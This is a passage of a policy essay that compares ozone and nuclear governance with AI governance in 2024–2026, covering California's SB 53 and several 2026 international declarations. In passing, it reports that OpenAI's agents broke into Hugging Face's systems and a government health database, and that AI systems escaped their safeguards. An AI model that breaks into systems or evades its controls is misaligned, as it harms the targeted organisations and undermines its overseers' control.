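| Who approves the experts' text | The experts | Governments, for the summary |

The comparison shows that a strong, agreed assessment is not enough to make governments act. It does not show what else is needed, because ozone was the easier problem in almost every row of the table. It also does not show whether having governments approve the text helps or harms. The ozone panels wrote without government approval and governments made deep cuts, but governments might have made the same cuts if delegates had argued over every sentence. Kyoto ran into trouble over costs and fairness, which better wording in a summary would not have solved.

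The ozone scientists also made a significant difference. Reagan's economic advisers could not have estimated how many lives a treaty would save without research linking CFCs to ozone loss and ozone loss to cancer. In Barrett's terms, the experts changed how much governments believed they would lose by doing nothing, while new products reduced the losses from acting.

Frontier AI partly resembles both ozone depletion and climate change. A few companies build the models, as a few companies made CFCs, but many businesses now depend on the models, and no safer product does everything they do. The ozone panels helped by working out which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals governments could restrict cheaply. An AI panel could similarly publish what each test and safeguard costs a developer, along with the evidence on risk.

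## Nuclear technology: a failed plan for control and safety rules after accidents

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, five consultants to the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the plants that made material for bombs. This was more drastic than the later ozone treaty, under which companies kept their factories and governments limited what the factories produced. Governments never set up the authority, and the nuclear safety rules they did adopt, mostly after accidents, are much weaker.

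### The consultants' plan

The United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission, and American officials assumed that other countries would look to them for a plan. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare one. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. In January the committee appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. The other four members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and executives of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric.

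Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Oppenheimer taught the others about atomic energy and then led the drafting. They say the others knew little or nothing about it, which is unfair to Charles Thomas of Monsanto, a chemist who had directed part of the work on the bomb.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues explain that they had expected only to list some options. After more than seven weeks of almost full-time work, including visits to Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, they agreed on a single plan.

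Many people at the time wanted countries to outlaw atomic weapons and let inspectors check that they complied. The consultants began with this idea and concluded that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to produce a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was really for. They would need to understand its technology as well as its operators did. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job.

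The plan was to move all dangerous nuclear work from countries to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do most other research and operate safer kinds of reactor under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

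The consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that none would have a large advantage if the system collapsed. They estimated that a country diverting fuel from one of the safer reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons, which would give others time to react.

The weakest part of the design was its plan to run the safer power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope meant to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that skilled engineers could remove the isotope, but thought this would take a major effort. Other scientists, and Groves, soon criticised them for relying on the idea, and it never became an effective safeguard. The mistake was serious because the consultants themselves estimated that about half of any large atomic power industry would use these reactors.

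### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and obtained the power to make policy himself.

Accounts differ on how much Baruch altered the consultants' plan. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, lists one major change, to enforcement. The consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, and said no country should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to escape it.

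Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch reduced the Authority's role and left mining and refining to private industry. His speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), partly supports this. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, but wanted arrangements for mines to depend on local conditions.

Zaidi and Dafoe also criticise Baruch for starting with a survey of uranium, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. But the consultants had also planned to begin with raw materials, and neither their plan nor his set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. Much of the imbalance therefore came from the consultants' design. Baruch was also more realistic than the consultants about denatured fuel, warning that the public had overestimated it as a safety measure.

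### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before it knew whether any system of control worked. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto. In July he argued that weakening national sovereignty would threaten the whole future of the United Nations (Otago Daily Times, 1946).

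The Soviet position on inspection later softened, at least on paper. In July Gromyko called its importance greatly exaggerated, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned his superiors that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any form of verification. By November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, cautions that he may not have wanted an agreement or thought one possible. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Skobel'tsyn's warning seems to have improved the Soviet argument but not changed the policy.

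On 30 December 1946, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the commission's plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a US government chronology archived by ICAAD, a human rights group. Ten months later Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

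### Could a better plan have succeeded?

The plan for international control of nuclear technology probably could not have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. By the middle of 1946 the American government had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Inspectors with enough access to Soviet sites to reassure Washington would also have shown a likely enemy where to bomb. By the logic of Barrett's theory, the Soviet Union stood to lose more by joining than by staying out, because it would have given up its own route to a bomb while the United States still had several bombs.

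The fight over the veto may have mattered less than it seemed. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war or do nothing, whatever the voting rules were. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could not easily compromise.

The scientists greatly influenced the plan's design but had very little say in what politicians did with it. Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared, and they had put much of their energy that year into a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy at home. All five consultants were American, so nobody in Moscow had any stake in the text. Soviet physicists might have made it fairer, though Stalin would still have decided alone. These judgements rest on a single case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

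*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though a few have revived its central idea of international control for AI. They would have to work out how to protect the country that is behind while the leader still has its advantage, a problem the consultants could not solve.

### Three Mile Island and inspection by competitors

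Nuclear safety rules developed differently. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up a body to improve its own standards. In December 1979 the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

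INPO inspects plants with teams that include engineers on loan from other companies. In slides about the system, former INPO chief James Ellis says companies respond to blunt language, numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. The companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so they share the cost of each other's accidents. A poor grade can raise a plant's premiums, which gives its managers a financial reason to fix problems before they cause harm.

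The companies accepted INPO's oversight because one badly run plant could ruin them all. A later US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, concluded that INPO was in the industry's self-interest, since an industry's reputation depends on its worst members. The companies also needed government permission to operate. The US nuclear regulator NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes this arrangement as self-regulation through peer review, in which the industry oversees INPO but has given it authority to press individual members to change.

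It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made the plants. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO official calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" and gives most of the credit to the companies' own staff. But the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and no comparison separates the effect of those rules from INPO's. INPO also keeps its grades confidential. This probably makes engineers more willing to admit mistakes, but the public cannot check whether a low grade led to repairs.

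Other industries may find the system difficult to copy. In 2010 a co-chairman of the oil spill commission said it might recommend a body like INPO alongside strong federal regulation. The oil industry created a safety centre in 2011, but inside its main lobbying organisation. In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another company's reactor was not helping a rival. AI developers compete directly for customers and staff, and would have good reason to keep each other's engineers out. The insurance pressure would be easier to copy, provided an insurer could judge the risks and the developers needed its cover.

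### Two conventions in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. Five months later, on 26 September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions.

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government must promptly warn other countries if radioactive material may cross its borders and affect their safety. It has to say what happened, when and where. Warnings about accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary. Under the Convention on Assistance, a country can ask others for help, and they must quickly say whether they can provide it. Neither convention regulates how a country builds or runs its reactors.

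Governments could move so fast partly because the IAEA already had non-binding guidelines on both subjects, from 1984 and 1985. Government experts turned them into draft treaties in about four weeks that summer. The accident was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and the specialists already had a text to work from. The commitments were also easy to make, because a duty to warn requires little before an accident happens, every country with a reactor next door benefits from the rule, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had himself called for an early warning system in May.

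Nuclear operators also responded by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international counterpart to INPO, to share lessons and inspect each other's plants.

### Peer review between governments

Rules on reactor safety came eight years after the Chernobyl accident. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, countries with civil nuclear power plants promise to have safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years, each country is supposed to report on how it keeps these promises. The other member countries read the report, send questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting. The convention gives them no right to inspect a plant and sets no penalties for breaking its rules.

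The system depends on officials caring what their foreign colleagues think of them, and on what each country chooses to put in its report. The US regulator, the NRC, prepared the latest American report, *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), with INPO, the industry's own body. INPO knows the plants well, so its contribution is useful, but foreign reviewers have no independent way to test it.

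The convention is also lenient about old reactors. A country that cannot make a reactor safe enough should close it as soon as is practical, but may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account. Chernobyl kept producing electricity until December 2000. As with the ozone fund, financial help achieved what a general promise had not, and Ukraine agreed to close the plant in a 1995 deal with the G7 countries and the European Union.

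In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding area. Owners of existing plants would have to make improvements towards the same goal. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed the amendment. Upgrading old reactors could be very expensive, and the amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it, perhaps after many years.

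In February 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It contains much of the Swiss idea, but it is not legally binding, and its goal for existing plants is limited to improvements that are "reasonably practicable". Its supporters could argue that, unlike an amendment, it applied immediately to all parties. The European Union had already made a similar goal binding on its members in 2014. Those countries shared a court and had long accepted common rules, so they gave up much less than a country such as Russia would have.

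| Accident | What followed | Time taken | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO | Nine months | Grade a plant and affect its insurance costs |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | Five months | Receive a warning and offer help |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Eight years | Question a country's report on itself |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Vienna Declaration | Four years | Ask about progress towards a voluntary goal |

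### What the IAEA can enforce

Academics, heads of technology companies and the UN Secretary-General have all embraced the comparison between AI and nuclear technology, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). The IAEA is an obvious model for anyone who wants a world body for AI, as Norway and Finland do. Its inspections and its work on plant safety are separate jobs, though some people imagine them as one.

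One of the agency's jobs is writing safety standards. Committees of specialists nominated by member states prepare the drafts, and governments comment on them. The agency's board of 35 member states approves the most important standards. The standards bind the agency's own work and projects it assists, but otherwise each country decides whether to make them law. The agency also sends teams to review reactor safety, but only when a government invites them.

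The agency's other job is to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its authority comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, and from the agreements each country signs with the agency. Inspectors measure and count material, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's records. They do not judge whether reactors are safe. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

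Those five countries are also the ones the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. They do not have to accept the same inspections as other countries, and they choose which civilian sites to offer. An AI agency built on this model could inspect countries with no frontier developers and leave the United States and China largely alone. Even with good inspectors, it would then fail the first test of a globally recognised code.

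AI would also be harder to inspect. *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that nuclear energy depends on a few materials found in certain parts of the world. An inspector can weigh uranium, but AI models are software that private companies build, and international organisations are poorly suited to dealing directly with companies. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise think governments can verify nuclear activity more easily than AI development, and with less disruption to industry.

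After Chernobyl, governments agreed within months to warn each other about accidents. Neither that accident nor Fukushima persuaded them to give international inspectors a general right to enter a reactor and order repairs. They granted inspection rights because they feared each other's weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider powers in the 1990s after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Governments may therefore accept outside inspection of AI sooner if they worry about what a rival is building than if they worry about an accident at home.

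## What governments did with expert advice on AI from 2024 to 2026

California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025 without a disaster like Chernobyl to prompt it. The governor had earlier vetoed a stricter bill and announced the same day that experts would help the state, and the law followed their report. It reaches further than most state laws because so many AI companies are based in California. The California Governor's Office counts 32 of the world's top 50 there (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A year later, after AI agents had broken into real systems, several international declarations came in quick succession, but none has the force of law.

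### A veto and three experts

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, a bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to run safety tests on these models, and a new state board would have set standards for auditing them. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense campaign by the technology industry to defeat the bill. The legislature passed the bill with broad support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

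When California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He wrote that a law with that gap could give the public "a false sense of security" (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

On the same day, the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that Newsom had named three people to help the state develop safeguards. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Haas warned that officials sometimes ask for advice to justify a decision they have already made. Commissioning a study also gave Newsom time after he rejected the bill.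 But he could not be sure what the three would write, and a report in favour of regulation would make a second veto awkward.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report takes no position on any bill. It offers eight principles, summed up as "trust but verify", and argues for them partly from history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies' internal documents recorded climate risks, so a legislator who relies on what an industry chooses to publish may learn of a danger too late. The report states that it is not accusing AI developers of the same motives. It also cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases in which regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

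The group relied heavily on the *International AI Safety Report* for the capabilities and risks of AI. Bengio, who chairs that report, was one of the reviewers of the Californian draft. The group also adopted the report's "evidence dilemma" about whether to act early or wait, and proposed starting with rules that produce evidence. If developers must publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models, legislators will later know more about whether they need stricter rules. The group also advised officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

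### What reached the statute

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025, before the experts had published their draft. He said at the time that he was "closely monitoring" their work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The committee's briefing also quotes the evidence dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report*, so the international assessment reached Californian legislators both directly and through the governor's panel.

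Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The table compares the report's main recommendations with the bill as the committee described it in September 2025.

| The experts' principle | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
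| Publish safety information | Large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model | Any standard that the framework must meet |
| Outside evaluation | Large developers state how far outside evaluators took part | A duty to use them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who work on serious safety risks can report dangers without retaliation | Contractors |
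| Reports of incidents | Developers tell the state within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publication of individual reports |
| Thresholds that can change | A state department recommends updates to the definitions each year | Power to change them without the legislature |

Legislators weakened the bill over the summer. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, changes that the committee says were meant to answer opponents' concerns. They also raised the annual revenue above which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover.

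One exemption shows how hard it is to trace an expert's influence. The bill doesn't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information available elsewhere in much the same form. That is close to the group's advice about marginal risk, but the committee lists the exemption among the concessions to opponents.

The three leaders of the group welcomed the law, which they said "moves us towards" the principle of trust but verify, though it does much more for disclosure than for verification. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies hired to evaluate models get no protection from retaliation, although the experts had wanted legal protection for outside evaluators. It is also unclear what the state will do with the reports it receives. The critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out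 disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. The drafters of the EU's code similarly dropped discrimination from their list.

The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report it under this law only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

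### How much the panel mattered

KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* credits the experts with helping to lay the groundwork for SB 53, but its title suggests that the bill passed because it required less of companies than SB 1047 did. Newsom's record supports the second explanation. When he vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 also covers only models above a high threshold of computing power, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with large revenues, so his stated reason for the veto cannot explain why he signed SB 53.

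Even the weaker bill had serious opponents. Anthropic supported it, but two industry groups opposed it and three more asked for changes. Government Technology reports that some of the largest companies spent millions on a late campaign to stop it. The panel's report, written by three respected experts, probably made it easier for Newsom to sign under that pressure. It seems less likely that he would have refused such a mild bill without the report. Legislators in New York and Illinois were also considering bills to make frontier developers publish their safety plans and submit to annual audits, so the idea did not depend on the Californian panel.

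### The call of 21 September

The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By mid-September, several heads of leading AI companies were publicly asking for slower development, and the chair of the Financial Stability Board had warned G20 finance ministers that a single flaw in a widely used model could spread quickly through the banking system. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which Finlay wrote with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, describes both the company heads' requests and the chair's warning.

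Norway and Finland then organised a joint statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and lists 22 signatories. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the 22 represent 20 countries and the European Commission, one country fewer than early reports gave. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France did not sign at first. By 20 November, 32 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

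The leaders asked companies for independent evaluation and "mandatory pre-deployment testing", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reached a certain level of capability. The statement goes further than anything most of them had signed before, but it has no legal force. It also doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory, which only a legislature or regulator could do.

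### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI. France argued that frontier models fall within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because they make knowledge of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation, in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), notes that on the same day Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. In the General Assembly that week, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier.

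Four people briefed the Council, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted fast, accurate incident reports and common standards for measuring what models can do. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

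Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and a system to notify them of incidents that affect global security. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do. He warned against frightening the public with images from science fiction, and said the greater danger was powerful AI controlled by a few companies and countries.

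All four supported more openness about incidents, even though one of them runs the company whose agents caused the July break-in and another runs the company those agents attacked. Openness about incidents is therefore a good first subject for agreement. It is also one of the easier things for a developer to promise, because a company, like a state under the nuclear convention on early warning, has little to do until something goes wrong. The meeting was a briefing, so no government had to vote for any of these ideas.

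### Agreements that suited Washington

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American government made its own agreements that autumn, but they gave other countries no say over American companies.

In late September, the White House reached a voluntary accord with six American developers. The companies promised to hire an external auditor, which is the part of the accord that outsiders could check most easily. But an auditor paid by the company has less freedom than an inspector, and no foreign government is involved.

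The Center on International Cooperation describes the other, with China, as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Such a deal doesn't require either side to restrain its developers, and Trump and Xi had not defined any common safeguards by November.

### Paris: companies and governments sign the same text

The Paris Declaration of 9 November was the only international text of the autumn that developers and governments signed together. The first nine governments to sign were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The first nine companies included Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them. Two weeks later, President Macron put the totals at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*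 (2026).

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings of serious incidents. According to Global News, the standard format would let people compare models from different companies instead of relying on a developer's cryptic warnings about its own product. Governments also promise safe channels for employees to report dangers, a protection California had already put into law.

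The verbs in the Dutch government's copy of the declaration are carefully chosen. Developers "commit" to mechanisms for shutting down a model, even during training and internal use. This is the most useful promise in the declaration because it applies to in-house use, which the EU's code barely covers. Developers also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. They merely "acknowledge" the danger that users will strip the safeguards from openly available models.

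The declaration has no legal force, creates no body to check on the signatories, and doesn't say what happens if one breaks a promise. Some of the governments also have money at stake. Shortly before signing, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the nine companies. That won't necessarily make its officials lenient, but their government stands to gain if the company they oversee does well.

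To give the declaration force, Macron proposed at a later summit that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked partly because so many large economies applied them, and this condition would need similarly wide adoption. The declaration would also need more exact wording, since a customs officer or regulator could not tell whether a company had done what was "appropriate".

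### Bridgetown: a request with a deadline

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a framework for managing the risks of AI, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

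The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, but that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Many countries have little existing capacity for this. Gill cited World Bank figures that put the number of computer security incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend, but did not plan to negotiate a text. The summit ended with a call for more investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries.

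Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". Barbados is too small a market to force such terms on a frontier developer by itself. If many countries wrote the same terms into their contracts, developers would find them harder to refuse, and the countries would not have to negotiate a treaty first.

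| 2026 | Main promise or request | Who joined | Missing at the start | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Testing before release; explore a world institution | 20 countries and the European Commission, later 32 and the Commission | United States, China, Britain, France | None |
| Security Council, 23 September | Briefers asked for incident reporting and common standards | No signatures | Not applicable | None |
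| White House accord, late September | External auditors | Six American companies | Other governments and foreign developers | None |
| US-China dialogue, from September | Contact over AI incidents | United States and China | Everyone else | No treaty |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Common evaluation, shared warnings, shutdown mechanisms | Nine governments and nine companies, later 18 leaders and 11 companies | United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI | None |
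| Bridgetown, 23 November | Risk framework within a year | No negotiated text | Not applicable | None |

### Why some governments stay out

The American government's main objection to international rules on military AI is to who would make them. During its 2025–26 session, the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for further talks on military AI. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States also voted against a resolution to keep the systems that command nuclear weapons under human control, yet Trump reportedly accepted a similar rule in his November talks with Xi. These positions are consistent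 if the United States objects more to the UN's involvement than to the rule itself.

This view is defensible. A country with most of the leading developers would have one vote among 193 in a UN body, and states with no such industry could write the rules for its companies. Rivalry with China strengthens the case, since an American developer that slowed down to follow a UN rule would lose ground if a Chinese one ignored it. But the fear of being the only side to comply is also a reason to want verification, which neither country can get by acting alone.

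The Center on International Cooperation reports that China took the opposite side from the United States at the Security Council on the UN's role. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on cooperation in AI that 140 countries supported. But it did not initially join either the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. A UN process gives China a voice in writing the rules, while the two declarations were largely the work of European governments.

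Governments that do sign declarations often stop short of national law, for several reasons. Canada's government wants AI to bring economic growth, and it has used voluntary agreements with companies on matters such as noise and pollution from data centres. A voluntary text is quick to write and easy to change. In California, Bommasani and colleagues also saw an advantage in letting states try out their own rules, as long as the rules are similar enough that developers don't face a patchwork of duties. Guterres himself accepted that no single model would suit every country.

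Voting for a binding law can be politically risky at home, as the record spending against American state candidates who want tougher rules suggests. Delegates who sign a non-binding declaration abroad run no such risk, which may be one reason governments produced so many declarations and so few statutes in 2026.

A vote in the UN's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, shows that countries can also disagree over a text that asks very little of them. A resolution proposed by Russia opposed letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, called for wider access for developing countries and left out military uses. The committee adopted it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, as Vedomosti reported in *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov accused Western states of using their votes to put off important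 decisions. He was not a neutral observer, and many delegates may have voted against the sponsor as much as against the content. In February, only two countries had voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel, so the 57 votes are weak evidence of general opposition to UN work on AI.

### Enforcing the laws that exist

Some critics think governments are asking for new rules because they have not used the ones they have. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, told the news agency AWP in an article published by cash.ch that politicians were losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while developers carried on as before. He says the EU could enforce its AI legislation now, and both the EU and the United States could apply their laws against hacking. He expects the threat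 of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end reckless conduct.

The part about the EU is persuasive. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers without any other government's consent. Companies would learn more about what regulators expect from a few well-chosen cases than from another declaration. Hacking laws are harder to apply. Many of them depend on what a person intended, so a prosecutor would have to show what someone at the company knew about an agent's plans. Existing law also does little for countries such as Barbados, which have neither the staff to investigate a developer nor a market large enough to give them leverage over it.

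The two approaches can work together. The Californian experts thought that regulators could often respond to reports of harm with powers they already had, and that the reports would also show where they needed new ones. Spielkamp's complaint is therefore mainly about what governments do first, and a government that signed the Call for Control in September could answer it by opening an investigation.

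### Incidents, warnings and expert reports

The timing of the 2026 declarations suggests that the break-ins mattered. The Call for Control mentions AI systems that escape their safeguards and enter real-world systems before it mentions the warnings of "leading scientists and executives". The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident appeared on the same day as the Call, too late to have prompted it. The Panel's preliminary report came out earlier, but in the same month as the break-in, so the dates cannot show which of the two influenced governments. The effect of the company chiefs' warnings, issued a few days before the Call, is just as hard to separate from that of the break-ins, because some executives were reacting to the same incidents.

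The report and the break-in also cannot explain who signed. Every government could read the Panel's report and heard about Hugging Face, yet some signed within weeks and others stayed out. This fits poorly with Haas's theory, in which agreement among experts should move uncertain officials. The United States had at least as many experts as Norway, and more reason to pay attention, since the agents belonged to an American company. Barrett's theory fits better. Most of the first signatories have no frontier developer to restrain, so the Call's demands fell mainly on others. The theory also fits the companies' signatures in Paris, because the text left them so much room to decide what was appropriate.

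Kingdon's theory explains the speed, since the proposals were ready when attention came. In 2024, specialists surveyed by Uuk and colleagues rated outside audits and incident reporting among the most effective measures, and a year later the Californian report recommended outside evaluation and incident reporting. Norway and Finland acted as policy entrepreneurs. Expert work probably counted most in supplying the content of the declarations, rather than in the decision to make them. But developers had already accepted some outside testing at Bletchley Park in 2023, so diplomats might have written much the same text without reading any of the reports.

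The experts and the diplomats had little contact. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the discussions on safety at the UN's Global Dialogue in July, where the Panel presented its report, found that scientists and negotiators were working separately, with "no structured way to talk to one another". They asked the UN to create a formal channel before the next Dialogue in May 2027. In California, by contrast, the senator who wrote the bill followed the work of the state's panel from the start, and the governor who had convened the panel had to decide whether to sign the bill.

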